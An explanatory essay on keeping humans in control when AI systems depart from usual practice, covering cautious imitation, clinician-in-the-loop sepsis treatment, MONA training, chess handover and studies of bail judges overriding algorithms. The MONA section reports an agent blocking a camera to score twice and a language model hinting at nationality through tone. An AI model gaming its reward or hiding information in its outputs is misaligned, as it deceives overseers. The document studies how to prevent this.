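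Suppose the imitator has kept two models of a driver at a stop sign. One predicts a full stop 70% of the time and a roll 30% of the time, while the other predicts 40% and 60%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it stops 40% of the time, rolls 30% of the time and asks the remaining 30%. If either model gives no probability to driving onto the pavement, the imitator never does that on its own. Likewise, as long as an accurate model of people is among those kept, the imitator asks instead of following the programs that predict people will start maximising a score in 2040.

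If the correct model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the person would be. The person may also choose that action when asked, so with a 30% chance of asking, the action is at most 1.3 times as likely as if the person always acted. These factors multiply over many decisions, as a quantilizer's do, but each gets closer to 1 as the imitator asks less often.

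Questions become rarer because each answer takes weight away from models that predicted it badly, so the models that remain increasingly agree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved a limit on this. If you cube the chance of asking at each step and add up the results over the imitator's whole life, the expected total is at most:

S = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Here |A| is the number of available actions and *w* is the starting weight of the correct model. A steady 10% chance of asking would add 0.001 at every step, and the total would eventually exceed any limit, so the chance can't stay that high. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often.

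They also bound the chance of a dangerous event. Suppose the event would have probability *p* over *t* steps if the person acted throughout. The chance that it happens under the imitator while the correct model stays among those kept is at most:

t²S / (27 · [ln(x / ln(1 + x))]³), where x is the cube root of t²S/(27p)

The bound falls to zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. In an example with 100 decisions between two actions, half of the starting weight is on the correct model and α = 0.05. To guarantee that the event has less than a 1% chance, *p* would have to be smaller than one divided by a number with thousands of digits. The bound also doesn't cover the case where the imitator drops the correct model at some point, which has a chance of up to α/*w*, or 10% here.

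The imitator did much better than this in a small simulation. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, choosing four yes-or-no features each time, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Clients left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began with 531,441 possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which needed a recommendation, it asked the agent an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

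Imitating real people requires far richer models. The imitator is computable in principle if its models are all the programs that run within a set time limit, but there are too many to run in practice. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a program that predicts a person well would be much longer. Designers would also have to choose α without knowing *w*, and the proofs assume that one of the models is exactly right. An approach that takes less computation is to train several neural networks and check when they disagree, as Menda and colleagues did in 2019. But networks that learn from the same recordings can make the same mistake and agree on the wrong action.

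Asking makes a decision easy to oversee, because the question draws the person's attention and the system waits for the answer. Waiting works better for restaurant recommendations than for a car travelling at 50 km/h. Asking also does little to prevent errors the imitator shares with people, because it asks when it can't predict what a person would do, whether or not the person would be right. Once it has learned that a driver always rolls through empty junctions, it will do the same without asking.

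### Offering several treatments

A system can suggest something better than the usual action and still leave the choice to a person. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this for sepsis. Models of sepsis treatment usually score treatments only on survival, so two doses can score almost the same even if one has worse side effects. Tang and colleagues therefore trained their system to offer every treatment that scores nearly as well as the best one, so the clinician can consider side effects, cost and what the patient wants.

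The designer chooses a margin, such as 5%, and the patient's expected score must stay within 5% of the best possible score even if the clinician picks the worst treatment on offer at every step from then on. A simpler rule would offer any treatment that lowers the expected score by no more than 5%, assuming all later choices are perfect. But clinicians could then lose 5% at each decision, which would leave only 54% of the best score after 12 decisions.

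The researchers used records of 20,940 patients and sorted the patients' conditions into states the same way the AI Clinician did. The system could offer only treatments that doctors had given at least five times in the same state. With the 5% margin, it offered more than one treatment in half of the states.

| Policy | Estimated score, first method | Estimated score, second method |
|---|---|---|
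| Always the single best treatment | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Any treatment in the offered set | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The clinicians' own decisions scored 73.1. All the estimates for the new policies come from old records, so they have the same weaknesses as the earlier evaluations of sepsis models. The system also sometimes rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to no treatment, which looks odd. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been so ill that the treatment made little difference. A doctor would at least see that the two options are very different and could ask why the system offered both.

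No clinicians used the system, so the study doesn't show whether they would choose well. The method also offered fewer alternatives for sicker patients, for whom clinicians may need the most help. If the usual treatment is much worse than the best one, it falls outside the margin. The clinician then sees only unfamiliar options and has to decide whether to trust the system.

### Approval before outcomes

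People often recognise a good idea that they would not have had themselves. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, uses this (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The system looks only a short way ahead and learns from an overseer's approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it:

reward now + expected later rewards

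A system can therefore learn a long plan whose steps make no sense to people, as long as the plan ends in a high score. MONA replaces the later rewards with a person's judgement:

reward now + overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to, so a step that prepares for a trick gets no extra reward unless the overseer thinks the step is useful.

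One of the experiments uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The system earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole, and the designers want it to push in only one. The camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the system can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, so the system learns to do it only if training gives that step credit for the second point.

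*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from the original training runs and adds a new test. In the original runs, approval came from an exact calculation of how much each step helped with the intended task. Heath replaced this calculation with a simple model trained to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour or the trick.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
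|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The system failed most of the time, and a system that can't push a box into a hole can't exploit the camera either. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could make the system more useful or bring the trick back.

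MONA gives up some performance by design. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game developed. An overseer would have rated it poorly in advance, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. However, Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the overseer's approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting system scores at least as well as the expert. It can therefore still learn a correction that few people would think of, provided the overseer can see its value once the system proposes it.

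This conflicts with the advice to learn from outcomes instead of copying doctors. Farquhar and colleagues found that approval must not depend on the results of the system's own actions. In another experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, and under ordinary training the model learned to hint at it through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this. But the hints came back when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary.

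An overseer can still use evidence from elsewhere. A doctor who has read a good trial of early vasopressin could approve an early start without waiting to see whether this patient survives. The overseer's knowledge then limits what the system can learn, so better medical evidence would allow more deviations.

MONA also doesn't protect against harm done in a single step, so designers have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm. Approval during training doesn't give anyone a way to stop the system once it is in use.

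### Handing over to a weaker partner

Stopping a system helps only if someone can take over from the situation it has created. A self-driving car might weave safely through heavy traffic by reacting faster than any person, but a driver who takes control halfway through could crash.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this problem in chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). They paired a strong program with Maia, a program that imitates weak players on Lichess. A coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it, and the partners did not confer. The strong program therefore had to reach positions that Maia could handle. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, a program that plays far better than any person.

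The most successful new partner considered who might play the next two moves and what Maia would do with them. Its team took 66.5% of the points against Leela's team, though the same program took only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Replacing it with a second copy of Maia did not produce the same advantage, so the advantage didn't come simply from being weaker than Leela.

Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. The new partner's moves were slightly weaker than Leela's, reducing that chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points compared with 1.16. But its Maia teammate made smaller mistakes, losing 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia playing with Leela.

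Some of the gain came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which has nothing to do with a safe handover. The partners were also programs rather than people. When the new partner used a general model of players to work with imitations of 23 individuals, its median score fell to 53.3%. Engines built for Maia lost when they had to play with a different program of about the same strength. A system that can hand over to an average driver may therefore leave an unusual driver in difficulty. Still, the experiment shows that designers can train a system to hand over well, and that making it more skilful doesn't automatically make it better at this.

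### When the reviewer is wrong

These methods all depend on human judgement. A reviewer who rejects whatever looks unfamiliar brings back the human error that the deviation was meant to correct, while one who trusts the system too much approves its mistakes.

Reviewing a system's unusual actions raises the share of helpful ones among those approved only if the reviewer can tell helpful proposals from harmful ones. Suppose a system proposes 100 unusual actions, of which 80 would help and 20 would do harm. Rejecting them all loses the 80 helpful actions, and approving them all lets through the 20 harmful ones. A reviewer who approves half at random lets through about 40 helpful actions and 10 harmful ones, so about one in five approved actions still does harm.

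Many reviewers can't reliably tell when to override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or commit another crime before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it and often did. Their overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

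The less accurate judges reacted too strongly to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, which the algorithm did not consider. Removing every judge's right to override would have lost some useful knowledge.

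This study shows that giving people the final say can make decisions worse. It doesn't measure how people react to unfamiliar proposals, because release and detention are both ordinary decisions.

The opposite error is also well documented. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to diagnose patients described in written cases. Advice from an ordinary AI model, with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations highlighting what the biased model's advice was based on should have exposed the problem, but they did not restore the clinicians' accuracy. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations pointed to irrelevant features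 such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Newer evidence also gives little reason to rely on explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was small enough to be due to chance.

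People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the effect did not come from better information. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, much as following common practice protects a doctor from a lawsuit.

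Putting more pressure on reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed. Telling reviewers to trust a system more, or less, may replace one kind of error with the other.

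### Checking decisions against later outcomes

A better approach is to find out which reviewers make good decisions, and on which kinds of case. For example, if a judge releases 80% of defendants, the bail study compares the misconduct rate among those people with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky. Because both groups are the same size, the comparison measures how well the judge chooses whom to release, regardless of how strict the judge is.

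But nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The courts in the study assigned cases to judges almost at random, so a lenient judge released many people whom a stricter one would have detained. The researchers used the behaviour of those people to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

When a reviewer blocks an unusual action, nobody finds out what it would have done. An organisation can learn some of this by assigning proposals to reviewers at random, because the results of actions approved by more permissive reviewers then show what could happen if stricter reviewers blocked fewer. Recording each reviewer's decision before and after they see the system's advice also shows how often the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one. The organisation can also include some deliberately bad proposals in a simulation to see who approves them,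 just as testers plant attacks to check security analysts.

Letting permissive reviewers try unusual actions is acceptable only if a mistake does little harm, which is a reason to begin with reversible actions. Farquhar and colleagues call it a sensible precaution to limit a system to low-risk actions, for example by preventing a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files. They warn that this is hard in open-ended settings, where a system can reach the same result in many ways. A series of reversible steps can also produce an irreversible result, as when daily releases of water empty a reservoir.

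A security operations centre could start a trial with software that only recommends disconnections while analysts work as usual. The centre could then let the software disconnect office laptops for ten minutes at a time in a randomly chosen half of its offices. If those offices lose less to attacks and interruptions combined than the others, the centre could extend the trial to other machines, but it should keep some offices on the old practice for comparison. The trial also creates records of actions that analysts never took, which safe policy improvement needs before it can adopt those actions.

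Medical trials are harder to run because stopping vasopressin doesn't reverse a death. They also need many patients. If starting the drug early lowers the death rate from 40% to 35%, a trial would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An independent committee would have to check the results during the trial and end it early if the new rule was doing harm.

A successful small trial is weak evidence about rare disasters. If 1,000 uses of a new action cause no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million uses without an accident. For harms that rare, designers still need to limit what the system can do, even after a successful trial.

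The timing of the review matters too. If an organisation keeps deleted files for 30 days but checks the system's work every three months, most of the mistaken deletions it finds will already be permanent.
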